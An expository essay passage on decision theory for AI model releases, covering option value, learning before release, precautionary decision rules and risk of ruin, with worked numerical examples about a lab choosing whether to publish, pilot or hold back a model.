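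Waiting rarely reveals for certain whether a model is harmful. Suppose instead that the lab will have a test that catches a harmful model with probability t and never fails a harmless one. In the two-period example, the quasi-option value is then 0.72t, and waiting is better if t is above about 28%, so the test can be worth waiting for even if it misses most harmful models.

But a test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Suppose the test can only raise the lab's estimate of p from 8% to 9% or lower it to 7%. Both are below 10%, so the lab would publish in the second period either way. Waiting for the test therefore has no quasi-option value, and the lab should publish now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) proves a general version of this for the gradual use of a natural resource, where the prospect of better information leads to more caution only if some of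 the possible news would make the planner stop and some would not.

### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined a different option value in 1994. They compared a business investment to a financial option, which allows its owner to buy a share at a set price but does not oblige them to. Their option value is how much more the best plan is worth when a firm can invest now or later, and will learn in between, than when it must invest now or never. In the model-release example, this is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52.

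The quasi-option value is how much learning adds if the lab waits. The Dixit–Pindyck value is how much more the lab gets by being able to wait than it would have got without that option. The table gives both for three probabilities of harm.

| Probability of harm | Net present value of publishing now | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
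| 4% | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | Publish now |
| 8% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.52 | Wait |
| 12% | −0.40 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Wait |

At 4%, the quasi-option value is positive, but the lab should still publish now. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) separates quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information because of cases like this. A lab that is going to publish now gains nothing from information that arrives later, although it would gain if it waited. A lab therefore can't justify a delay just by showing that it would learn something useful by waiting.

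When the chance that the model is harmful is 12%, the prospect of learning more makes the lab less restrictive. The lab would never publish if it had to decide now, but if it can wait, there is an 88% chance that it will find the model harmless and publish it. Permanently rejecting a model because of present doubts can also be a mistake.

Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two option values are equivalent. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms they share, which works only if waiting is the best plan both with and without learning. In the example with an 8% probability of harm, a lab that will learn nothing does better to publish now, so the terms don't cancel and the difference is 0.52, not 0.72. Traeger shows that the two values are equal in some cases, for example when the net present value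 and the simple option value are both zero.

Either value leads to the right decision if the lab uses it correctly. A lab that uses the Dixit–Pindyck value should wait whenever that value is positive, and otherwise publish now if the net present value is positive. Traeger thinks this rule is probably easier to apply, but that the other two values are more informative about why waiting is worthwhile. If most of the value of waiting is quasi-option value, the lab should make sure the research it is waiting for gets done.

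Discounting, which gives later benefits less weight, makes waiting less attractive. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Acting now has a net present value of 1. If β is the value today of one unit in the next period, the simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is better only if their sum is greater than 1, which means β must be greater than two-thirds. A lab that thinks its model will be obsolete in a year may have a low β.

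### Better information and partial release

The effect of learning is harder to work out when a lab can choose how widely to release a model, as it often can. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked how a first decision should change if the decision-maker expects better information before the next one. He counts one source of information as better than another if everyone who bases a decision on it does at least as well as they would with the other. Better information also spreads the decision-maker's possible updated beliefs further apart without changing their average. A perfect test would move a lab's 8% estimate to either 0 or 100%, while a poor one might move it to 7% or 9%.

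For all-or-nothing decisions, Epstein confirms that better information never makes the irreversible choice more attractive. For choices of degree, he gives a condition. Let x be the first decision, let ξ be the decision-maker's beliefs after learning, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected payoff that is then achievable. What matters is the slope Jₓ, the value of a little more x:

- If Jₓ is convex in ξ, better information never lowers the best x.
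- If Jₓ is concave in ξ, better information never raises the best x.
- If Jₓ is neither, the answer depends on which two sources of information the decision-maker is comparing.

The reason is Jensen's inequality again, since better information spreads out beliefs.

Epstein applies this to a planner who can irreversibly turn any share of a farm into highway. If each period's benefits depend only on that period's land use, the value of keeping a little more farmland is convex in beliefs. The planner should therefore pave less now if better information is coming.

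Partial release works the same way if the lab can widen a release but can't narrow it. In the previous section's example, with a 1% probability of failure, a benefit of 1.2s and damage of 100s² at scale s, the best scale was 60%. Now suppose there are two periods, each with this benefit and damage. If the lab will learn nothing, 60% is still best in both. If it will learn after the first period whether the model is safe, it should start at about 30%, then release the model to everybody if it is safe. The prospect of learning halves the initial release even though the damage curve and the probability of failure are unchanged.

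Epstein also found cases in which better information doesn't favour flexibility. In one, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will later learn something about the return on savings. Saving is the flexible choice because money already spent can't be recovered. Better information makes savings more useful, which encourages saving, but it also makes the person better off in future, which encourages spending now. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. Better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below one, reduces saving if it is above one, and has no effect if it is exactly one.

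### Harm that builds up

In the wilderness model, the first decision limits later choices but doesn't otherwise affect later welfare. Pollution is different because emissions from the first period stay in the air and add to emissions in the second. An AI model could cause this kind of harm if, for example, each month of use added to a stock of insecure code that attackers could exploit later.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't establish whether the prospect of learning justifies cutting emissions sooner. In some cases, the prospect of learning justifies higher emissions now, because people who expect to find out how bad warming will be can plan to cut emissions sharply if it is severe and avoid needless cuts if it is mild.

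Prevention can also be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that money spent on pollution-control equipment can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless. The risk of permanent damage is a reason to emit less while waiting for better information, but the risk of wasting money on equipment is a reason to build less of it. A lab faces a similar problem if it must decide whether to spend heavily on a safeguard before it knows whether the danger is real.

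Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention. In their model, people consume a potentially toxic good over two periods. Between the periods, researchers learn more about how toxic it is. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to total consumption minus the part of first-period consumption that has decayed.

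The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v(c), which gives welfare as a function of consumption after subtracting damage. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. It measures how fast, in proportion, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises, and someone with more of it will pay more to avoid a gamble. Absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. It measures how strongly somebody wants to save more when their future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces first-period consumption only if:

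P ≥ 2A

In words, prudence must be at least twice risk aversion. If it is exactly twice, better information has no effect unless there is also an irreversibility constraint. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if there are only two possible levels of toxicity, or if v belongs to a family that includes most of the standard utility functions. For other utility functions, the effect of better information can be in either direction.

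The condition comes from the same two opposing effects as in the savings problem. People who expect to learn more will manage the risk better later, so they can consume more now. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, consuming a lot after good news, so their future exposure varies more. Prudent people prepare for this by consuming less now. Risk aversion determines the strength of the first effect, and prudence determines the strength of the second.

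If relative risk aversion is constant at γ, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the best information they consider lowers first-period consumption from 10 to 4. First-period consumption falls to less than 2 if second-period consumption also can't be negative, meaning that people can't remove the toxin faster than it decays. With γ = 2 and no such constraint, better information raises first-period consumption. With the constraint, small improvements in information can lower it slightly, but further improvements raise it again.

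To apply this condition to harm functions, let h(x) be the welfare people lose when damage x reduces their consumption from some fixed level. Risk aversion is then A = h″/h′ and prudence is P = h‴/h″. Harm is convex when h″ is positive, so convex harm is equivalent to risk aversion here, but prudence also depends on the third derivative. If h(x) = x², prudence is zero and the condition fails. It also fails for x³ and every higher power. In Gollier and colleagues' model without the constraint, a lab with any of these harm functions should take more risk now if it expects to learn more later. Convex harm may still make the lab more cautious overall, even though the prospect of learning makes it less cautious.

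Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that better information favours flexibility more often than this suggests. They argue that the condition P ≥ 2A is sufficient but not necessary, because it rests on Epstein's theorem, which gives only sufficient conditions. This is a good point about utility functions for which the effect of better information depends on the particular information. It doesn't help much if γ is constant and above 1, because Epstein's theorem then implies that better information never lowers first-period consumption unless there is an irreversibility constraint.

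More usefully, Narain and colleagues explain why the effect fails in the savings problem. Most models use one number for both risk aversion and the wish to keep consumption steady over time. When they separated the two in simulations, better information reduced saving only when people strongly wanted steady consumption, however risk-averse they were. A lab that simply adds up benefits and harms over time, as in the model-release example, has no preference for keeping them steady, so it should worry about this objection mainly if early use of the model adds directly to later harm.

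### Reversibility as a matter of degree

The examples so far have treated a release as either permanent or not. In the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) argues that reversibility is always a matter of degree. An action's effects may fade on their own, or people may be able to undo some of them, and MichaelA expects fading to matter more in most cases. For instance, if equally capable models would have been public within a year anyway, publishing one now does its extra harm mostly in that year.

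Graham-Tomasi's survey describes a definition of flexibility in which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, more new positions can be reached from it. Permanent development of wilderness is the extreme case, because no amount of money can bring the wilderness back.

In the model-release example, suppose that the lab learns the truth after the first period even if it has already released the model, and can then withdraw a harmful model at a cost of k. Releasing now is worth 0.20 in the first period and 0.92 − 0.08k in the second, compared with 0.92 for waiting. The lab should release now if k is less than 2.5. For other probabilities of harm, it should release now if:

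p < 1/(10 + k)

If withdrawing the model causes no loss, the threshold is 10%, the same as for a lab that must decide now or never. If withdrawing it causes a loss of 5, the threshold is about 6.7%. If the loss is 9 or more, the threshold is about 5.3%, because leaving the model in use causes a net loss of 9 and the lab gains nothing by withdrawing it.

The term k can include any harm that continues after the model is gone, so even a hosted model can have a high k. It also includes the ordinary loss from leaving customers without the model, as happened with Fable 5. Still, k is usually much lower for hosting a model than for publishing its weights, so a lab can reasonably accept a higher probability of harm when it hosts the model.

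### What waiting can close off

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis notes that the benefits a policy protects and the costs it imposes may both be impossible to recover. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) studies cases where permanent environmental damage is a reason to act early and sunk costs are a reason to act late. It finds that policy then depends on both an environmental threshold and an economic one.

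MichaelA distinguishes two ways delay can do harm. The benefits of acting may shrink gradually, or the chance to act may disappear. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to defenders before attackers have a similar one. If a lab waits until attackers have one, releasing the model can't undo the break-ins it might have prevented. A rival that acts first could also take away the opportunity.

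The Dixit–Pindyck value is the largest permanent loss, beyond the first period's forgone benefit, that a lab should accept in order to wait. In the example with an 8% probability of harm, it is 0.52, so the lab should publish now if waiting would cause a larger loss. If the danger is instead that the opportunity will disappear, waiting is worth 0.92 times the probability that the opportunity survives, and the lab should wait unless the chance of losing it is above about 57%.

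These figures assume the lab will learn the truth. If it will learn nothing, waiting is worth 0.20 and publishing now is worth 0.40, even if the opportunity is certain to survive. Under MichaelA's test, a lab should delay only if it expects to make a better-informed decision later or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. A lab that postpones a release should therefore be able to name the test result or change in circumstances it is waiting for, and say which result would lead it to release the model.

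## Precautionary decision rules

The thresholds in the previous section are only as reliable as the lab's estimate of the probability of harm, and for a new kind of model that estimate may be little better than a guess. Governments faced a similar problem with environmental damage when they agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* in 1992. Principle 15 states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for" putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

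The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. It leaves open how much to do. A stronger version, written by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, both versions leave it unclear how serious and how plausible a threat has to be. A precautionary decision rule is more definite because it picks an option, and it gives bad outcomes more weight than their estimated probability alone would.

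*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to want a precautionary decision rule, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance, and a lab could have either without the other. People who are ambiguity averse can't put a precise probability on each scenario, so they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. People who avoid risk give more weight to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities.

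### Rules for unreliable probabilities

Suppose a lab can release a model fully, pilot it with a small group of users, or hold it back. The model may turn out to be benign, moderately harmful, or severely harmful. The payoffs below are in units of welfare, so they already account for any curvature in the harm function.

| Option | Benign (95%) | Moderate (4.5%) | Severe (0.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
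| Release | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | 3.6 |
| Pilot | 4 | −5 | −100 | 3.1 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release has the highest expected value by a small margin. If probability shifts from the benign state to the severe one, the pilot is better once the probability of severe harm passes about 0.56%, and holding is better past about 3.5%. Few labs could estimate that probability precisely enough to distinguish 0.5% from 0.6%.

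Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities and selecting the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −100 and 0, so the lab holds the model back. It would do the same if the severe state had a probability of one in a trillion. Making severe harm a thousand times less likely would not improve an option's rating under this rule unless the lab could rule that harm out completely.

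Minimax regret also requires no probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 1,000 for release and 100 for the pilot, both in the severe state. For holding, it is 10, if the model is benign. The lab therefore holds the model back under this rule too.

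Maximin and minimax regret can disagree because minimax regret counts the benefits that a decision-maker gives up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would do harm of 5 to animals that drink there, while the death of the lake would be a harm of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die regardless. The worst outcome is a harm of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. But the largest possible regret is 7 from doing nothing, if the chemical would have worked, and only 5 from adding it, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson regards maximin's choice as the precautionary one. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

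A lab usually knows something about the probabilities, even if it can't settle on one figure. In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a rule for this situation, maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set C of probability distributions, calculates the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result:

Value of option f = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

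Suppose the lab thinks the probability of the severe state could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, with any increase taken from the probability of the benign state. Release and the pilot both do worst at 2%. At that probability, release is worth −11.6, the pilot 1.5 and holding 0, so the lab runs the pilot.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people's preferences follow this rule if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard, such as that preferences are complete and transitive. The fourth, certainty independence, means that if one option is better than another, it stays better when a lottery mixes each with the same sure outcome in the same proportion. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, means that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who doesn't know how many of an urn's balls are red and how many are black may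 find a bet on red as good as a bet on black. If they dislike unknown odds, they may prefer to let a coin toss choose the colour, because the chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever is in the urn.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but the lab still has to choose the set of probability distributions. The rule is the same as maximising expected utility if the set contains one distribution, and becomes maximin if it contains every possible distribution. In the release example, the lab would hold the model back if the set included any probability of severe harm above 3.5%. People who disagree about the release would then have to settle how high that probability could credibly be, which may be easier than agreeing on a best estimate.

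Some choices don't depend on caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines choosing one option over another as "objectively rational" if the first does at least as well under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. If the probability of severe harm ranges from 0.5% to 2%, the pilot beats holding under every distribution, but release beats the pilot under some and loses under others. A lab could therefore reject holding without a precautionary rule, and would need one only to decide between release and the pilot.

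### Risk aversion over welfare

A lab could trust its probabilities completely and still want to give bad outcomes extra weight. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that allows this, risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The value of the option is:

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

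The decision-maker starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that gain. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(P) = P², uncertain gains count for less than they do in expected utility, so worse outcomes get more weight.

With r(P) = P², the values in the release example are:

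- Release: −1,000 + 0.995² × 980 + 0.95² × 30 = −2.7
- Pilot: −100 + 0.995² × 95 + 0.95² × 9 = 2.2

The lab therefore runs the pilot, even though it is sure that the probability of severe harm is 0.5%. The table compares all five rules.

| Rule | Release | Pilot | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0 | Release |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −1,000 | −100 | 0 | Hold |
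| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Hold |
| Maxmin expected utility (severe harm at 0.5–2%) | −11.6 | 1.5 | 0 | Pilot |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(P) = P² | −2.7 | 2.2 | 0 | Pilot |

If r(P) is P raised to some power, the pilot is best when the exponent is between about 1.1 and 4.5. Buchak speculates that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. By this standard, a lab that trusted the probabilities in the example could reasonably release the model or run the pilot, but not hold the model back.

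This kind of risk aversion is different from convex harm. The harm function measures how bad an outcome is, while the risk function determines how much the outcome's probability counts, given how it ranks against the option's other outcomes, so a lab can use both without counting the same harm twice. Defenders of expected utility reply that it already allows for caution, because u includes the disproportionate harm of large losses. Buchak answers that how much people value each outcome doesn't determine how they should trade a good chance of something decent against a small chance of something wonderful. No argument shows that everyone should make this trade in the same way.

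Rheinberger and Treich objected that a planner who curves welfare may choose worse odds for everybody. Buchak partly avoids this problem by starting from the risk attitudes of the people affected. Under Buchak's "Risk Principle", a decision-maker who doesn't know someone's attitude assumes the most risk-avoidant one within reason. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to set off.

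Risk aversion can reverse a decision about climate policy. In Buchak's illustration, unlimited emissions give future people a 5% chance of losing 10,000 and a 95% chance of gaining 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of the loss to 1% but removes the gain. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for limits. With a risk exponent of 2.5, limits have the higher value, at about −248 compared with −764 for unlimited emissions.

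The argument is weaker for most AI releases, because many of the people at risk are alive and a lab could ask them. It applies better to harms that last for generations, or that fall on people who have no say in the release and get little from it.

### How the rules use probability and the shape of harm

Maximin makes no use of the shape of the harm function, though it may appeal to people who care most about severity. It uses only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, which is the same whether harm is convex, linear or concave. Raising the severe loss from 1,000 to a million would not change the decision. Minimax regret also ignores probability, but it depends on the size of gains and losses. If a benign model were worth 150 with full release and 60 with a pilot, holding it back could lead to a regret of 150, and the pilot to a regret of at most 100. The lab would therefore run the pilot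 under minimax regret, but would still hold the model back under maximin.

Expected value depends equally on probability and harm. In the example, raising either the probability of the severe state or the losses in it by 12% is enough to make the pilot better than release. Maxmin expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility use the same information but give more weight to bad outcomes, so convex harm affects them at least as much.

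For very rare disasters, the harm function can matter more than the risk function. With r(P) = Pᵏ, a rare worst outcome gets a weight of about k times its probability, and the most cautious attitude Buchak allows makes that only about 2.6 times. But if harm grows with the square of severity, an outcome ten times as severe does a hundred times the harm. A lab that uses linear harm and a cautious risk function may therefore give less weight to a catastrophe than one that uses convex harm and ordinary expected value.

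The choice also depends on how damage grows with the scale of deployment. The pilot does well under maxmin expected utility because it causes a tenth as much damage as full release in the severe state. If it caused more than about 18% as much, its expected value at a 2% probability of that state would be negative, and the lab would hold the model back.

### When maximin is reasonable

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defends it only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

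- The decision-maker has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance is an everyday example of precaution, and acting on climate change may be another. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that cutting emissions would permanently reduce US output by about 2%. If income per person would otherwise double by 2060, it would double by 2062 instead. If the estimate is right, most people would lose little by taking this precaution.

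Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many different rules recommend it, so the case gives no reason to prefer maximin when precautions require large sacrifices. Buchak similarly argues that the second condition rarely holds, because policies usually differ in important ways even if no disaster happens. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, uses examples from navigation to argue that a set of different practices fits people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle.

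The second condition is probably the hardest for a lab to meet. A lab might give up little by holding back a model that is only slightly more convenient than the previous one. But if the model could speed up medical research, the benefits of release would be too large to ignore, and the lab would need a rule that weighs them against the risk.

### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle are paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every option creates some risk. Holding back an AI model, for example, could leave people without a defence against attackers who have a similar model.

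Suppose the release example has a fourth possible state, in which attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere and only organisations with the lab's model can protect themselves. There, the loss is 20 with full release, 50 with a pilot and 300 if the lab holds the model back. A rule against any option that might cause a loss above 50 now forbids all three, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. Maximin still selects the pilot, because its largest possible loss is 100, compared with 300 for holding and 1,000 for release.

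Steel avoids paralysis by defining proportionality, the idea that precautions should match the plausibility and severity of a threat, in terms of consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing, from the precautions that pass this test, the one that sacrifices the least. In the four-state example, a limit of 50 fails because it rules out every precaution, but a limit of 200 allows the pilot. In the original three-state example, a limit of 200 allows both the pilot and holding, and the pilot is the efficient choice because it gives up less of the benefit.

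This is a good answer to the charge that precaution can never recommend anything. But the lab must still choose a limit, since in the three-state example a limit of 50 is also consistent and allows only holding. Steel wants people to set the required evidence and the level of harm case by case, so his approach uses both probability and severity without a fixed formula for combining them.

Too little precaution may also be a greater risk than too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's review of supposed cases of excessive precaution, in many of which regulators had imposed no rule at all. In others, the measures were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, however, often did serious and lasting harm. Steel thinks there is a bias towards delay when an influential group stands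 to make a short-term gain and the harm is uncertain or distant. AI labs face similar incentives, although evidence about pollution and food additives can't show how large the bias is for AI.

The philosopher Martin Peterson argues more formally that the precautionary principle contradicts widely accepted conditions of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* describes this as one of the most-cited arguments against the principle. But the argument doesn't defeat every precautionary rule. Buchak shows that risk-weighted expected utility satisfies Peterson's conditions as long as moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better. Maximin violates this requirement because it ignores such improvements unless they remove the worst outcome.

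Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Under one, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, which Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* (2008) lists as one of three economic effects that may be consistent with the precautionary principle. The other two are ambiguity aversion and the precautionary effect, which depends on the prudence condition in the previous section.

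Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein gives two grounds for this. The first is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, which is a reason to calculate expected value properly, including the harm function and the tail, but not to replace it. The second is that under uncertainty, unlike under risk, people don't know the probabilities. This does support a rule such as maxmin expected utility.

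### Repeated exposure and ruin

A lab that releases several models a year takes the same kind of risk again and again. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that this makes even small risks of ruin unacceptable. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin within n exposures has the same form as the earlier formula for at least one leak:

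1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a risk of ruin that looks small, such as one in ten thousand, the cumulative chance of ruin reaches about 63% after 10,000 exposures and approaches certainty as exposures continue.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm to anything fragile is convex, meaning that it grows faster than its cause. Someone who falls ten metres, for example, suffers more than ten times the injury of someone who falls one metre. In their view, harm becomes infinite as destruction becomes total, because the whole future is lost. Any probability of infinite harm, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit, so they conclude that people should avoid such risks regardless of the gains.

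"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) limits its rule against risking ruin to harms that could spread through a whole system and have a fat tail. It recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident stays local, and severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants. By the same test, most damage from AI models would call for ordinary risk management, while help with starting a pandemic might fall under the rule against risking ruin.

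The formula is correct, but it implies certain ruin only if p, the chance of ruin from each release, doesn't fall fast enough. If p starts at one in ten thousand and halves with every release, the total probability of ruin never reaches two in ten thousand. The formula is more useful as a reason to limit the total risk of a series of releases. If each release has a 0.5% chance of ruin, 20 releases carry a total risk of about 9.5%. To keep that total below 1%, the lab would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.05%.

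If ruin counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has the same expected harm as an even chance, so a lab comparing expected harm would have no reason to prefer the safer option. The dismal theorem, an economic result about fat tails, also leads to infinite expected losses. The lab could instead choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but its decision would then depend entirely on that probability and not on the shape of the harm function.

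Deploying a technology and withholding it can both carry a chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reject the claim that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger has other causes and other remedies. This reply works if the danger of going without a technology is local or people can deal with it in some other way. It doesn't help a lab that believes its model could either cause a pandemic or help stop one. That lab has to compare the two probabilities.

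### Far-fetched scenarios

Rules that ignore probability are easy to manipulate by adding scenarios. Suppose somebody adds one in which the world loses nothing if the lab releases its model to everyone and 2,000 if it doesn't. Holding and the pilot now each have a worst outcome of −2,000, compared with −1,000 for full release, so maximin switches to full release, however unlikely the new scenario is. Gollier and Treich warn that people may exploit a lack of evidence to promote their own interests, and a rule like this would make that easy.

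One reply is to exclude unrealistic scenarios, as Gardiner's fourth condition does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik proposes that a threat should count only if scientific arguments, such as a precedent or a close analogy, support its plausibility, though it need not be probable. Requiring a minimum level of evidence for a threat would also help, but Steel points out that this doesn't prevent paralysis, since the harms of a precaution may meet that requirement too.

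Taleb and colleagues discuss the objection that their reasoning would require people to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They answer that the monster could harm only people in Loch Ness, so there is no risk of ruin. They answer a second objection, that scratching one's nose might set off a global disaster, by arguing that nature has survived trillions of small variations. The first reply doesn't apply to imaginary global disasters, and the second depends on a long safety record, which a new AI model doesn't have.

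Rules that use probability are less sensitive to unlikely scenarios. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million to the pilot would lower its risk-weighted value, with r(P) = P², by only about 0.002. Under maxmin expected utility, the effect depends on the highest probability the lab allows for the new state. An unlikely scenario can still strongly affect the results of both rules if its loss is large enough, as it can with expected value.

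### Inconsistency over time

Precautionary rules can also lead a lab to make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose a lab that uses r(P) = P² is about to test a model. The test has an even chance of clearing the model, which would then be worth 10. Otherwise, the result will be unclear, and the lab will have to choose between a pilot, which is worth 4 for certain, and full release, which has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing.

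Before the test, a plan to release the model after an unclear result has an 80% chance of yielding 10, so its value is 0.8² × 10 = 6.4. A plan to run the pilot instead guarantees 4 and has an even chance of 10, so its value is 4 + 0.5² × 6 = 5.5. The lab therefore plans to release. But if the result is unclear, release is worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 and the pilot is worth 4, so the lab changes its mind, even though it had already planned for that result. A lab that maximised expected value would choose release both times.

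Maxmin expected utility can cause similar reversals, because the probabilities that are worst for a whole plan may not be the worst after a particular test result. Buchak proposes evaluating whole paths of choices instead of each choice alone. In the example, the lab would commit to releasing the model after an unclear result and keep to that plan. This restores consistency, but the lab then has to take a risk it would reject if it were deciding afresh.

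Judging a series of decisions together can make a lab bolder or more cautious than judging each one alone. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a sure $4. A cautious person might refuse a single toss, but over 100 tosses the chance of averaging less than $4 a toss is below 2%. Repetition averages out recoverable losses, but it raises the total chance of ruin, which later gains can't offset because ruin ends the series. A lab could therefore accept many small, repairable failures over the series while strictly limiting the total chance of an irreparable one.

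Keeping to a plan is harder if someone else will make the later decision. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* models this over two periods, with irreversible choices and decision-makers who differ in optimism. In the model, precaution is justified in more cases when the same person decides in both periods, and an elected decision-maker takes precautions less often than would be best for society.

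## Economic models of when to release AI

In the earlier example of a lab that might publish a model's weights, waiting was valuable because the lab would learn whether the model was harmful just by waiting one period. Since 2023, economists have built models of AI adoption that make different assumptions about how people find out about harm, and their conclusions about how fast to adopt AI differ too. Most of these models describe a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants what is best for everybody. A lab choosing how widely to release an AI model faces much the same problem, except that other people bear most of the harm.

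### Learning while waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but with probability p it will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage equal to δ times the technology's quality, since a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. With probability η, a sector that has switched can't switch back. The planner is risk-neutral, so the harm function is linear.

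If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. While none arrives, the planner becomes more confident that none will:

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

With λ at 5%, a p of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40, no matter how few sectors use the technology. This is learning before release, in which people learn about harms from tests and the passage of time, without wide use.

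A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

Q_N − Q_O > pλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

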